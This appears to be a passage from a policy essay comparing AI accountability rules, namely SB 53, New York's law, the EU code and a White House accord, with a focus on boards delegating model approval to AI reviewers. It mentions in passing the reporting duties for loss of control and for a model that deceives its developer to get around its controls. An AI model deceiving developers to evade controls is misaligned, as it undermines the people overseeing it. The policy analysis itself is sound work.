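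All of these rules put the main duty on the company. None lets prosecutors charge an executive personally, the way they did in *United States v. Park*. A director who voted for AI approval would therefore face consequences under these rules only indirectly, if the company or its shareholders took action against her.

The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. SB 53 applies its heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the provider far more than a fine.

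The events that trigger a duty to explain also differ. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives 72 hours. But under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could fall outside both definitions. The EU code is broader here, giving signatories five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach.

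In its early form, SB 813 would have let a private body certify a developer's model, and the developer could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over injuries or damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to let outsiders examine their safety cases. But it would also have reduced what an injured person could recover from the company, which would be fair only if the certifier did its job properly. The bill would have delegated a public judgement to private bodies, much as the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing, although the certifiers were supposed to be independent of the developers.

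The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, asks for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored the accord would not be breaking any law. Boeing had no such board committee. An active one could ask the directors' questions about an AI reviewer before anyone was hurt, and its minutes would help identify who had approved what.

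The European code comes closest to requiring that whoever delegates a decision be identifiable. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, and they must divide responsibility for managing those risks among the board, executives and other staff. A company could still let an AI reviewer make the decision, but it would have to say which managers are responsible for the risk that the reviewer might be wrong. The Act's better-known requirement of human oversight doesn't cover a developer's decision to accept its own model, because it applies to high-risk systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants.

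SB 53 could restrain AI approval, although its text doesn't mention this effect. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it governs itself and how it reviews risk before deploying a model or using one extensively inside the company. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework says that named executives make the final decision, letting an AI reviewer make it would be a violation. The board could still delegate the decision by changing the framework, but the company would have to publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would know about the delegation.
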